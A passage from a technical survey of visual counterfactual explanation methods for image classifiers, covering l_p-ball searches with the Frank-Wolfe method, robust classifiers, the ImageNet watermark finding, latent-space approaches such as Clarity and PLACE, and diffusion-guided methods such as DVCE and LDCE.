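The images within distance ε of the original form an *l_p ball*, so ε limits how much the image can change. Maximising the log probability is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss, so only the treatment of distance is new. The objective comes from *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020), which used the straight-line distance, p = 2.

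The pixel search with a threshold stops once the target probability is high enough. This search instead maximizes the target probability within the budget, so it will usually use the whole budget even if a smaller change would have been enough to change the classifier's answer. If the budget is too small, the answer may not change at all.

An image that minimises the loss plus a distance penalty with weight λ also has the lowest loss of all images at least as close to the original. Every λ therefore corresponds to some radius ε, but the user can't tell which one before running the search.

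### How p affects the changes

The l_p distance is

‖x' − x‖p = ( |x'1 − x1|^p + … + |x'n − xn|^p )^(1/p)

Suppose the budget is just large enough to change one pixel by 0.8. The table shows what happens if the search spreads the same budget evenly over 100 pixels.

| p | Change per pixel | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.037 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 8.0 |

If every pixel affects the score equally, spreading a change of fixed l_p size from one pixel to 100 leaves its effect the same at p = 1, but makes it 4.6 times as large at p = 1.5 and ten times as large at p = 2. A higher p therefore favours many faint changes over a few strong ones.

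In a real image, some pixels affect the score more than others. For a linear score, the size of the best change to a pixel with derivative w is proportional to |w|^(1/(p−1)), as long as no pixel reaches black or white. If one pixel's derivative is a tenth of another's, it changes a tenth as much at p = 2 and a hundredth as much at p = 1.5. At p = 1, only the pixel with the largest |w| changes.

This fits what Boreiko and colleagues saw on ImageNet. The changes spread across the background with p = 2, while single pixels turned unnatural colours with p = 1. They chose p = 1.5 as a compromise, and its changes fell mostly on the object.

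They checked this on 2,048 photographs in which the object's outline was known. In one, the search turned a Samoyed into a Pomeranian. The changes lay on average 78 pixels from the dog at p = 2 and 3 pixels at p = 1.5. At p = 1 they lay almost entirely on the dog, but the classifier's confidence in "Pomeranian" reached only 0.33, compared with 0.94 and 0.99 for the other two. Over all the photographs, the overlap between the changed region and the object (their shared area divided by their combined area) was 0.05 for p = 1, 0.38 for p = 1.5 and 0.35 for p = 2, so p = 1.5 was only slightly better than p = 2 by this measure.

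### Why not projected gradient ascent?

The standard way to stay within a budget is *projected gradient ascent*. After each gradient step, it replaces the image with the closest one in the allowed set:

x' ← P( x' + η · ∇x' log p(y' | x') )

P is the projection, which is trivial to compute for the l_2 ball. For example, if the change has length 15 and the budget is 12, the projection multiplies the change by 0.8. Fast algorithms also exist for p = 1.

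At p = 1.5 there is no such formula. Boreiko and colleagues write that no efficient projection is available, which is fair if "efficient" means fast enough to repeat at every step. *A unified analysis of convex and non-convex lp-ball projection problems* (Won, Lange and Xu, 2022) computes the projection by an iterative search. With a million numbers and p = 1.5, their method took about 8 seconds on one processor core, and a less accurate alternative took about 2. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers. If the time grows in proportion to the size, the projections alone would take between two and eight minutes per image over the 375 steps that Boreiko and colleagues use.

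### The Frank-Wolfe method

Boreiko and colleagues instead use the *Frank-Wolfe method*, which needs no projection. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient w of the target's log probability at the current image.
2. Find the allowed image s with the highest value of w · s. This would be the best image if the log probability were linear with gradient w.
3. Move part of the way there: x' ← (1 − γ) · x' + γ · s, with γ between 0 and 1.

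The ball is convex, meaning a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Since the search moves towards s but never past it, the new image is always within the budget.

Step 2 is much easier than a projection. Combettes and Pokutta (2021), in *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets*, give a direct formula for every p above 1. At p = 1.5 it changes pixel i of the original by

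ε · sign(wi) · wi² / ‖w‖3²

For two pixels with derivatives 3 and 1 and a budget of 0.5, the formula gives changes of 0.49 and 0.05, compared with 0.47 and 0.16 at p = 2. The advantage over projection also extends beyond these balls. In *High-precision linear minimization is no slower than projection*, Woodstock (2025) proves that on any compact convex set, solving the linear problem takes at most a constant factor more computation than projection.

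The formula ignores the limits on pixel values. Earlier attacks applied it and then clipped the result, which wastes part of the budget. Suppose the first pixel in the example starts at 0.8, so it can rise by only 0.2. Clipping leaves the second pixel's change at 0.05, although the budget allows 0.41. Boreiko and colleagues derive an exact solution that stays within both the budget and the pixel range. It caps each pixel's change at the distance to black or white and divides the remaining budget among the other pixels. Most of the computation is sorting the pixels. In their tests, this gave a small but consistent improvement over clipping.

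The step size is

γ = M / (2 + √k)

where k is the number of iterations so far and M starts at 2. The first step therefore goes all the way to s, and later steps are shorter. The appendix prints the denominator as √(k + 2), which would make the first step larger than 1 and could take the image out of the ball, so the version in the main text is presumably the correct one.

At set checkpoints, the algorithm multiplies M by 0.75 if progress is poor. It uses two tests from Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). M shrinks if fewer than 75 per cent of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective, or if the best value has not improved since then and M did not shrink at that checkpoint. The checkpoints depend on the total number of iterations, so a longer search explores for longer before it settles.

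Boreiko and colleagues run 75 iterations from each of five random starts and keep the image with the highest target probability. They compared the adaptive step with many fixed and decaying steps. The adaptive step reached the highest average log probability with 75 iterations and the second highest with 25 and 125.

This method also uses gradients, although Theobald and colleagues contrast it with gradient-based ones. The vector w is the negative gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and backpropagation computes it in the same way. The method differs from the plain pixel search in its fixed budget and its optimiser.

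### Why the classifier has to be robust

Neither the budget nor the optimiser keeps the image realistic. On an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, the search reached high confidence without adding any visible feature of the target class. Augustin and colleagues had found the same with p = 2, where the search added only fine-grained noise. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) also reports that attacks on ordinary classifiers produce imperceptible noise.

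The realism has to come from the classifier, and Boreiko and colleagues use one with *adversarial training*:

minimise over the weights: the average over training images of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of loss(f(x + δ), y)

Here y is the correct label and r is the size of the attack. For each batch of images, training first searches for the small change δ that increases the classifier's loss the most, then adjusts the weights so that the classifier still gives the right answer.

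Adversarial training changes the gradients with respect to the pixels. In a linear classifier, an l_2 attack of radius r can lower the score of the correct class by at most r times the length of the gradient. Training therefore penalises large gradients unless they improve accuracy by more than they help the attacker. Faint changes that add up across thousands of pixels help the attacker a great deal, so the classifier learns to rely less on such patterns. The search then has to make visible changes to the image to change a robust classifier's answer.

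Ordinary training does not constrain the gradients in this way. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites this result as a reason to use robust classifiers when steering image generators, and *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses them to steer diffusion models.

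Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, had already used a robust classifier's gradients to turn horses into zebras and apples into oranges. They did this without a generative model, by raising the score of the new class. But some of their robust classifiers for horses and zebras relied on the background, so the search changed the background instead of the animal. Making a classifier robust therefore reveals the features it uses, but doesn't ensure that they are the right ones.

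*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) finds that gradients look meaningful when a classifier is moderately robust, but not when it is weakly or excessively robust. Boreiko and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Training with an l_2 attack radius of 0.1 was not enough, radii from 0.25 to 0.75 gave similar images, and a radius of 1 produced more artefacts.

Robust classifiers are less accurate. The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.0 per cent of ImageNet test images correctly, while the robust version in the main experiments managed only 57.5 per cent. The robust ImageNet model that Santurkar and colleagues used was 45 per cent accurate. The loss is smaller on easier data such as CIFAR-10, where Augustin and colleagues measured 96.2 per cent for an ordinary network, 90.8 per cent after adversarial training, and 93.5 per cent with their own training method.

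As with DeDUCE, someone with an ordinary classifier would have to train a replacement and explain that instead. Here, the replacement can also be much less accurate than the original.

### Image quality and the user study

To measure realism, Boreiko and colleagues use the *Fréchet Inception Distance*, or FID, which compares two collections of images. A network called Inception turns each image into a list of features. The FID fits one Gaussian to the features of each collection, with means μ1 and μ2 and covariances Σ1 and Σ2, and computes

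FID = ‖μ1 − μ2‖² + trace( Σ1 + Σ2 − 2(Σ1Σ2)^(1/2) )

A lower score means that the altered images are, as a group, more like real photographs. It says nothing about any single image.

Images that have hardly changed can get a good FID score, as they can in the pooled test that Van Looveren and Klaise ran on digits. Boreiko and colleagues therefore also started from unusual photographs, taken from ImageNet-O and from ImageNet-A, a set of difficult images. These photographs need real changes before they resemble ordinary ImageNet pictures. At p = 1.5, the ordinary ResNet-50's counterfactuals showed no features of the new class, yet they scored 9.4 on test images, not far behind the robust classifier's 6.9. On the unusual photographs, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 50.3, against 22.6 for the robust classifier.

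They also asked 18 machine-learning researchers, none of whom worked on visual counterfactuals, to judge images for 94 targets. For each target, the participants saw the images for all three values of p and marked which looked realistic, which introduced meaningful features of the target class, and which made subtle but understandable changes. They could mark several or none. The table gives the results for the robust classifier.

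| p | FID, test images | FID, unusual photographs | Realistic | Meaningful | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | 35.7 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| 1.5 | 6.9 | 22.6 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| 2 | 7.9 | 23.1 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

p = 1.5 is clearly better than p = 1, but its advantage over p = 2 is smaller. That advantage was statistically significant for realism (p-value 0.02) and subtlety (0.00005), while the two were level on meaningful features. These p-values are only approximate because the test treated the answers as independent, although the same 18 people judged all the images.

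The FID advantage also depends on the classifier. Boreiko and colleagues took an existing robust network, trained against l_2 attacks, and briefly trained it further against l_∞ attacks, which limit the largest change to any pixel, and l_1 attacks. Before this extra training, p = 2 had the slightly better average FID, 15.6 against 16.4.

Even at p = 1.5, participants called the images realistic less than 40 per cent of the time. The lowest-rated images came from trying to turn a paddle into a bearskin hat, which required a larger change than the budget allowed. Another attempt failed because a black-and-white football would have had to turn yellow all over to become a tennis ball. The classifier's confidence for that image stayed below 80 per cent even with the largest budget, whereas successful counterfactuals typically reached at least 97 per cent. Users can therefore treat low confidence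 as a sign that a counterfactual has failed.

### The watermark behind "granny smith"

The strongest evidence that the method is useful is an error it exposed in ImageNet classifiers. When Boreiko and colleagues searched for counterfactuals of the class "granny smith", a green apple, marks that looked like text kept appearing in the images. Almost none of the training images for this class contain text, so they suspected watermarks. They checked the 1,300 training images by hand and found watermarks on 90, 53 of them from one photo agency, iStockphoto. No other class seemed to have so many watermarks of a single type.

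They then tested the suspicion without counterfactuals, by adding the iStockphoto watermark to the test images. The robust classifier had correctly labelled one image a bell pepper with 95 per cent confidence. After the watermark was added, it labelled the image a Granny Smith with 65 per cent confidence. The table shows the effect on *precision*, the share of images labelled "granny smith" that show one, and on *recall*, the share of real Granny Smiths that the classifier finds.

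| Classifier | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 61.1% | 43.8% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 90.3% | 53.2% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 90.3% | 68.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

The counterfactuals came only from the robust classifier, but the two ordinary classifiers made the same error. This eases the concern about explaining a replacement network, at least for errors that come from shared training data. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that JFT-300M, a private dataset used to train EfficientNet-B7, contains the same watermarks. The shared error doesn't establish this, because EfficientNet-B7 also learned from ImageNet.

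If the test set has 30 Granny Smiths, as all the percentages suggest, the number of other objects mislabelled as Granny Smiths rose from 14 to 27 for the robust classifier and from 3 to 22 for the ordinary ResNet-50, out of tens of thousands of watermarked images. The watermark makes the classifiers more likely to answer "granny smith", but it is rarely enough by itself to produce that answer.

The method exposed similar problems in two other classes. Counterfactuals for "white shark" often showed a grid instead of a shark, and many training photographs of white sharks include the bars of a diver's cage. Counterfactuals for "tench", a fish that anglers like to hold up for the camera, sometimes included human fingers or faces. Boreiko and colleagues did not test either problem by adding bars or hands to other images. The features also appeared at p = 2, so finding them did not depend on choosing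 p = 1.5.

### Is the method too sensitive?

Theobald and colleagues set this approach aside in 2022 as "sensitive to multiple hyperparameters and adversarial robustness". They gave no experiment to support this, and their 2024 version omits the remark.

The first half of the objection is weak. The step size adjusts automatically, so the user chooses only p, ε, and the number of iterations and restarts, which is fewer choices than the prototype method requires. Boreiko et al. also argue that a budget is easier to interpret than λ, and it does guarantee that no image moves further than the user allowed. But an l_1.5 distance of 50 means little to a person, and no single value suits every image. They chose 50 for ImageNet and 6 for the much smaller CIFAR-10 images so that the changes were visible and the confidence was high on average. These budgets were too small for some images, and they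 recommend letting users vary the budget and watch the image change.

The method does need a robust classifier, as Boreiko et al. say, and the type of robustness also matters. With p = 1.5, counterfactuals from a ResNet-50 trained only against l_∞ attacks had an average FID of 23.8, compared with 14.8 for the classifier in the main experiments. One further round of training against several types of attack lowered the ResNet-50's average to 15.1.

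However, Theobald and colleagues use adversarial training for the classifiers in their own experiments, including those for the latent searches, because it improves the counterfactuals. A latent search depends less on a robust classifier because it also has a generator to keep the image realistic, whereas the l_p search relies entirely on the classifier. Four of the five researchers behind the l_p method soon moved to a generative model. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues write in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* that they did so because existing methods either work only on robust classifiers and often leave unrealistic artefacts, or can handle only a few classes.

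## Theobald et al. train the classifier in the latent space

The latent searches and the l_p search both explain a classifier that takes pixels as input. Theobald et al. replace it with classifiers that take the codes of a VAE. Their method, Clarity, appeared as a preprint in 2022 and as a shorter conference paper in 2024. Theobald's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Deep Learning for Mining and Analyzing Astronomical Data* (2023), adds further experiments.

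### Three failures on MNIST

Theobald and colleagues first tested earlier methods on MNIST. The plain pixel search used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each pixel value. The search produced the failed 1 from the first section, a noisy picture made from a 5.

The method of Schut et al., using an ensemble of 50 networks, failed to turn the same 5 into a 1. After 500 steps, the probability of a 1 was still about 0.00001. The method probably didn't fail for lack of steps, since it needs only about 190 on average to produce a counterfactual.

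REVISE reached its threshold of 0.99, but the images were poor. When it changed a 6 into a 3, the result was ambiguous, and when it changed the 5 into a 1, the result resembled no digit. Theobald and colleagues then averaged the loss over 50 classifiers, a variant they call REVISE-ensemble, but the images hardly improved.

Noise in the gradient can't fully explain these last failures. While REVISE turned a 0 into a 9, Theobald et al. compared the gradient on the pixels with the part of it that a change to the latent code can produce. Halfway through the search, the VAE was filtering out a lot of noise around the digit.

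### The plateau effect

Theobald and colleagues blame the shape of the classifier's output:

1. In the space of all pixel arrays, the training images of each class form an isolated island. The gap between two islands contains almost no training images.
2. A classifier trained on pixels can put its border anywhere in this gap. Cross-entropy training rewards confident answers, so the target probability jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 inside the gap and stays almost flat on either side. The flat parts are the plateaus.
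3. The VAE gives most of its latent space to realistic images and squeezes the gap into a thin layer. Along a path through the latent space, the jump is therefore even steeper.
4. Descent on the code crosses the border in a few steps. The target probability passes 0.99 and the search stops, although the image is not yet realistic.

For example, let t = 0 be the original image and t = 1 a typical image of the target class. A steep classifier computes p = sigmoid(100(t − 0.5)), and a gentle one computes p = sigmoid(10(t − 0.5)). Both change their answer at t = 0.5. With a threshold of 0.99, the search stops at t = 0.55 under the steep classifier and at t = 0.96 under the gentle one.

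Averaging several steep classifiers doesn't help much. With five whose borders are evenly spaced from 0.46 to 0.54, the search still stops at 0.57. This would explain why REVISE-ensemble was hardly better than REVISE.

The search can leave the original image even though the probability is almost flat on the lower plateau, because the loss has a slope of size 1 − p with respect to the target's score. On the upper plateau this slope nearly vanishes, so a search with a higher threshold would slow down there.

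### Evidence from interpolation

To test this account, Theobald and colleagues encoded two digits of different classes as z1 and z2 and moved in a straight line between the codes:

z(t) = (1 − t) · z1 + t · z2, with t from 0 to 1

Theobald et al. trained 50 classifiers on pixels and 50 on latent codes, then tested them along paths through the latent space. At each point, the pixel classifiers classified the decoded image, and the latent classifiers classified the code itself. On the paths from 6 to 3 and from 5 to 1, the pixel classifiers' outputs jumped steeply between plateaus, while the latent classifiers' outputs changed gradually and stayed uncertain where the image was ambiguous.

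On the path from 6 to 3, the pixel classifiers' target probability also rose and fell several times. A search can get stuck at one of these local peaks. In a search from a 3 to an 8, REVISE-ensemble took more than 200 steps to escape such a peak and still produced an unrealistic image.

Theobald and colleagues also compared a path between the codes of a 5 and a 1 with a direct blend of their pixels. The pixel classifiers' jumps took up a smaller share of the path between the codes than of the pixel blend, as expected from step 3.

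These curves show that the classifiers differ in steepness, but not that steepness causes the bad images. The latent classifiers are also tiny, which could make them smoother. Theobald and colleagues call the plateau explanation a conjecture in the 2024 paper.

Dividing a pixel classifier's scores by a constant before computing the probabilities would be one way to test this. In the example, dividing by ten turns the steep classifier into the gentle one without changing any of its answers. If REVISE then produced good digits, steepness would be the main cause. If it still failed, the local peaks would be a more likely cause, because rescaling a two-class score doesn't remove them.

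In *LeapFactual*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer a related explanation, arguing that a latent search typically stops just past the border the classifier has learned, which may be short of the true border between the classes. In their test on a variant of MNIST, a latent gradient search reached the target class in 82.8 per cent of cases, compared with 98.7 per cent for their own method, which uses a flow model. They attribute most of the latent search's failures to vanishing gradients that stopped it early. Theobald and colleagues' REVISE examples mostly failed in the opposite way, by reaching the target class too easily.

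### Clarity's objective and algorithm

Clarity first trains a VAE, then freezes its encoder and trains an ensemble of classifiers on the codes. On MNIST the code has 16 numbers, and each classifier has two hidden layers of 16 units, which comes to about 700 weights. The search minimises

(1/M) · Σm loss(fm(z'), y') + λ · d(z, z')

Here fm is one of the M latent classifiers, z is the code of the original image, and d is the L1 distance between the codes. The algorithm is short:

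1. Encode the image and take the mean of the encoder's output distribution as the starting code, so that every run gives the same result.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the code and take a step with Adam.
3. Repeat step 2 until the average target probability exceeds 0.99 or the search reaches its limit of steps.
4. Decode the final code to an image.

Unlike REVISE, Clarity needs no gradient through the decoder, because its classifiers take the latent code as input and its distance term compares codes. The decoder runs only once, at the end of each search. Theobald et al. report that this makes each search about ten times faster.

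Training the classifier in the latent space and using an ensemble both seem to matter. A single latent classifier turned a 6 into a convincing 3 with the same stroke thickness, but the 1 it produced was still blurred and ambiguous. An ensemble produced a recognisable 1.

Because the search skips the decoder, it never checks the finished picture. *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) showed that a VAE does not necessarily encode its own generated images consistently. If a user feeds Clarity's counterfactual back into the encoder, the new code may differ from z', and the ensemble could give it another label. *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* (Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues, 2024) adds a training term to reduce this mismatch in a similar model. Clarity has no such term, so users should re-encode the image and check its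 label.

The results also depend on the size of the code. Theobald et al. tried codes of 8, 16, 32 and 64 numbers on one MNIST example. With 8, the digit was too faint, and with 32 or 64 it became an arbitrary symbol. They attribute the arbitrary symbols to the larger latent space, which has more empty regions where the search can stop. If they are right, training on codes reduces the original problem only when the code is small enough.

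### Results on digits and faces

Both papers show the same six digit changes, such as 3 to 8 and 2 to 1. All six of Clarity's images look like the target digit. REVISE-ensemble produced an unrealistic 0, an ambiguous 9 and an 8 that does not look like an 8.

For CelebA, the task was to change only hair colour. REVISE-ensemble changed a person's apparent gender or added makeup more often than Clarity, which stayed closer to the original. Theobald et al. call these results preliminary, partly because the VAE blurs faces. They show only a few faces for comparison, whereas Joshi and colleagues had counted gender changes with a separate classifier.

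The two papers thus rely on chosen examples, which Theobald and colleagues judged by eye. They also chose λ by eye in the 2024 paper. The thesis reports measurements on 100 random digit changes and 50 random hair-colour changes. IM1 is the realism score from Van Looveren and Klaise. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Data | Method | IM1 | L1 distance between codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Plain pixel search | 1.06 | 4.82 |
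| MNIST | REVISE-ensemble | 0.93 | 2.76 |
| MNIST | Clarity | 0.68 | 3.34 |
| CelebA | REVISE-ensemble | 1.24 | 10.38 |
| CelebA | Clarity | 1.35 | 9.73 |

On MNIST, the evidence for Clarity is good: its images were clearly more realistic by this measure, although they moved further than those of REVISE-ensemble. The evidence is weak on the photographs in CelebA, where both differences are small compared with the variation between faces and could easily be due to chance.

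The latent classifiers were slightly less accurate than the pixel classifiers. On MNIST, their accuracy was 96 per cent in the preprint, 97 in the thesis and 98 in the 2024 paper, compared with about 99 for the pixel classifiers. Even at 98 per cent, they made about twice as many errors as the pixel classifiers.

### Explanation by design or after the fact

Clarity's main limitation is that it can explain only its own classifiers, so someone who already uses a pixel classifier can't inspect it with Clarity. Theobald and colleagues say the method is not a debugging tool for external classifiers, and recommend it for applications where a model has to be explainable from the start.

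Building the explanation into the model avoids a problem with REVISE, which misses details that its generator cannot draw. Clarity's classifiers take only the code as input, and the decoder draws the picture from that same code, so the classifiers can't use details that the encoder has discarded.

The same restriction can reduce accuracy. A VAE learns to reproduce whole images, so it may drop a small detail that decides the class. MNIST is a weak test of this problem. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are harder to classify, GdVAE reached 65.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.0 per cent for a similar model with a separate classifier. Haselhoff and colleagues trained the classifier and VAE together, which should help the code keep the details that matter for the class. Clarity finishes training its encoder before training the classifiers, so its encoder doesn't have this advantage.

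GdVAE does gain a simpler search. With two classes, its classifier computes a linear score w · z + b, so the nearest code with a chosen score s has an exact formula:

z' = z + [ (s − w · z − b) / (w · w) ] · w

This needs no descent at all, and a user can request any confidence by choosing s.

A model that is explainable by design can still learn the wrong features. Theobald trained Clarity to separate simulated images of single galaxies from images of two overlapping ones, after adjusting the brightness to make the network rely on shape. The search tended to turn a single galaxy into two by putting a second galaxy on top of the first, which made the centre brighter. From these counterfactuals, Theobald concluded that the classifier still relied mostly on brightness.

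### Keeping the existing classifier

Other researchers have tried to improve the latent search without replacing the classifier. In *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) change how the search measures distance between codes. Distances are greater where the decoder is uncertain, so the path tends to stay near the training data. On census records, 100 steps of this search changed the classifier's answer in 96 per cent of cases, compared with 99 per cent for ordinary latent descent, but its results were much closer to real records. They tested only tabular data.

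Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, start from the plateau effect and Clarity's need for retraining. Their method, PLACE, searches the latent space of an autoencoder but keeps a separate, frozen classifier that takes images. Its loss has four weighted terms:

- The decision term is max(0.5 + ε − p(y' | G(z')), 0). With ε = 0.05, as on CelebA, it falls to zero once the target probability reaches 0.55.
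- The distance term is ‖z − z'‖₂.
- The plausibility term is −log pF(z' | y'), where a normalizing flow F estimates how common the code is among images of the target class.
- The perceptual term is LPIPS, which compares the original and altered images by their activations in another network.

The plausibility term addresses the plateau problem because it can keep pulling the code towards typical examples of the class even where the classifier's output is flat. But the user has to set four weights, and the gradient passes through the decoder again.

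Lenkiewicz and colleagues compared the three latent methods on changing smiles in CelebA images of 256 by 256 pixels. All three changed the classifier's answer every time.

| Method | LPIPS | FID | L2 distance | Log density | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.244 | 105.0 | 79.0 | −2,210 | 10,424 |
| REVISE | 0.952 | 442.7 | 265.4 | −1,909 | 4,269 |
| PLACE | 0.210 | 124.3 | 92.7 | −1,951 | 7,526 |

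Higher is better for log density, and lower is better for the other columns. PLACE changed the faces least as measured by LPIPS, while Clarity had the best FID and L2 distance. REVISE had the highest density but by far the worst FID, so a code to which the flow assigns a high density can still produce a poor picture.

On MNIST, PLACE had the best log density, −120.7, compared with −134.1 for Clarity and −135.7 for REVISE. This is unsurprising, because only PLACE optimises this density. PLACE's L2 distance was slightly larger, 16.0 against about 13.8 for the other two. Lenkiewicz and colleagues report no separate realism score for the digits, so it is unclear whether PLACE fixes the unrealistic images that led to the plateau diagnosis.

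## Diffusion and flow models steered by the classifier

VAEs and GANs can generate convincing digits and faces, but ImageNet photographs vary far more, so from 2022 researchers turned to *diffusion models*, which generate such photographs more realistically. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps, and a classifier can push the image towards the target class at each step.

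### Adding noise and removing it

Training mixes a real image x with random noise ε:

xt = √αt · x + √(1 − αt) · ε

As the step number t rises, αt falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, until xt is almost pure noise. A network learns to predict ε from xt and t. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise.

A counterfactual has to resemble the original, so the search starts from a noisy copy of it:

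1. Add noise to the original, but only part of the way.
2. Predict the noise in the current image and use it to estimate the clean image, x̂t.
3. Pass x̂t to the classifier and compute the gradient of the target's log probability. Also compute the gradient of the distance between x̂t and the original.
4. Take one denoising step, shifted in the direction that raises the probability and lowers the distance.
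5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

More noise at the start leaves more room for change but erases more of the original.

In step 4, the diffusion model computes a mean μ and a variance Σ for the slightly less noisy image. The guidance shifts the mean before the model draws that image:

μ ← μ + Σ · ∇xt [ Cc · log p(y' | x̂t) − Cd · d(x, x̂t) ]

The weights Cc and Cd scale the two terms. The bracket is the usual objective, cross-entropy plus a distance penalty, with its sign reversed. The method still follows the gradient of that objective, but each step also removes noise, which moves the image back towards realistic ones.

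### Getting useful gradients from noisy images

A classifier trained only on clean photographs is unreliable on noisy ones, so following its gradient on xt may add an adversarial pattern instead of a feature of the target class. Another classifier could be trained on noisy images, but the counterfactuals would then explain the new classifier instead of the original. DiME, a 2022 method by Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, runs the denoising process to the end at every step, so that the original classifier always receives a clean image. With 100 steps, this takes about 5,000 runs of the denoising network instead of 100.

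A cheaper option is to estimate the clean image in one step, by solving the noising formula for x:

x̂t = ( xt − √(1 − αt) · predicted noise ) / √αt

Estimating the clean image from the noisy one multiplies any error in the predicted noise by √((1 − αt)/αt), which is 1 at αt = 0.5 and about 10 at αt = 0.01. The estimate is therefore poor when the image is mostly noise.

Even a good estimate does not make an ordinary classifier's gradient meaningful. When Augustin and colleagues steered a diffusion model with an ordinary Swin Transformer classifier, the images hardly changed, and the small changes resembled those in adversarial examples.

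### A cone around the classifier's gradient

Their 2022 method, DVCE, solves this problem with the help of a robust classifier. Let v be the gradient of the classifier under study and w the gradient of the robust one. All directions within 30° of v form a cone. If w lies inside the cone, DVCE follows w. Otherwise it projects w onto the cone's surface, which gives the direction

u = cos 30° · v/‖v‖ + sin 30° · w⊥/‖w⊥‖

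Here w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to v. If the two gradients are perpendicular, u is 0.87 of a unit step along v plus 0.5 of a unit step along w. Because u is within 30° of v, a small enough step along u raises the probability that the classifier under study assigns to the target class.

DVCE also divides each gradient by its length before applying the weights, for the same reason that DeDUCE rescales its two terms. The same settings, Cc = 0.1 and Cd = 0.15, then worked across images and classifiers. The search uses the L1 distance and starts from step 100 of 200.

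For their main comparison, Augustin and colleagues studied a robust ResNet-50 because the l_p search works only on robust classifiers. They also adapted Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method. The last three columns give the share of images that 20 participants judged to have each property.

| Method | FID | Mean confidence | L1.5 distance | Meaningful | Realistic | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
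| DVCE | 17.6 | 0.932 | 293 | 62.0% | 34.7% | 45.0% |
| l_1.5 ball | 25.6 | 0.945 | 139 | 48.4% | 24.6% | 50.6% |
| Blended Diffusion | 27.9 | 0.825 | 722 | 38.7% | 52.2% | 31.0% |

DVCE had the best FID and the most meaningful changes, but it moved the images about twice as far as the l_p search. Blended Diffusion's high realism score is misleading, because participants could call an image realistic even if it didn't show the target class.

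DVCE skips the cone projection when the classifier is already robust, so none of these figures test the projection. For ordinary classifiers, Augustin and colleagues show examples, most of which reach a confidence above 0.9. DVCE was still a large step in 2022, when they described it as the first method that could explain arbitrary ImageNet classifiers.

Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, object that the robust classifier determines most of the picture. They measured the angle between the two gradients while DVCE edited 100 images and found that it exceeded 60° in about 98 per cent of cases, so the projection was almost always active. When they steered with the robust classifier alone, the results looked very similar, even though v makes up the larger part of u. This is probably because v consists mostly of fine noise, which the denoising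 steps remove, while the visible shapes in w remain.

### Filtering the gradient without a robust classifier

Farid and colleagues' own method, LDCE, uses a *latent diffusion model*, which adds and removes noise in the latent space of an autoencoder and decodes the result to an image. This takes less computation than working on the pixels. One version of LDCE uses a model trained on ImageNet classes. The other uses a variant of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and can edit pets, flowers and faces without further training.

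Plain gradient descent on the autoencoder's code, without the diffusion model, produced only imperceptible, adversarial changes. This autoencoder can evidently reproduce adversarial noise, so searching in a latent space does not always prevent it.

LDCE filters the classifier's gradient by using the diffusion model's own knowledge of the target class. The model can predict the noise with or without a description of the class, and the difference between the two predictions points towards that class. *Classifier-free guidance*, which *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes, steers an image with this difference alone. That would reveal nothing about the classifier under study, so LDCE uses the difference only as a reference:

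1. At each position in the latent code, compute the angle between the classifier's gradient and the difference.
2. Keep the gradient where the angle is below a threshold, between 45° and 55° in the experiments, and set it to zero elsewhere.
3. Combine what remains with the gradient of the distance, and add both to the noise prediction made without a class description.

In the 2024 conference version of the paper, Schrodi, Farid and colleagues tested the methods with an ordinary ResNet-50 and 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The *flip rate* is the share of counterfactuals that the classifier puts in the target class.

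| Method | FID | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 15.1 | 99.6% |
| LDCE, class labels, no filter | 21.7 | 98.4% |
| LDCE, class labels, filter | 14.0 | 83.1% |
| LDCE, text, no filter | 38.0 | 98.5% |
| LDCE, text, filter | 21.0 | 84.4% |

The filter makes the images more realistic but lowers the flip rate by about 15 percentage points. The 2023 preprint had reported an FID of 23.9 and a flip rate of 84.0 per cent for DVCE, which made LDCE look clearly better. With the later figures, LDCE's remaining advantages are that it needs no robust classifier and its text version works on many datasets.

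### Restricting the edit to one region

Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, prune the gradient by location instead. Their method, ECED, works as follows:

1. Score-CAM, a heatmap method, scores how much each part of the image supports the original class. The parts that score above 0.5 become the editable region.
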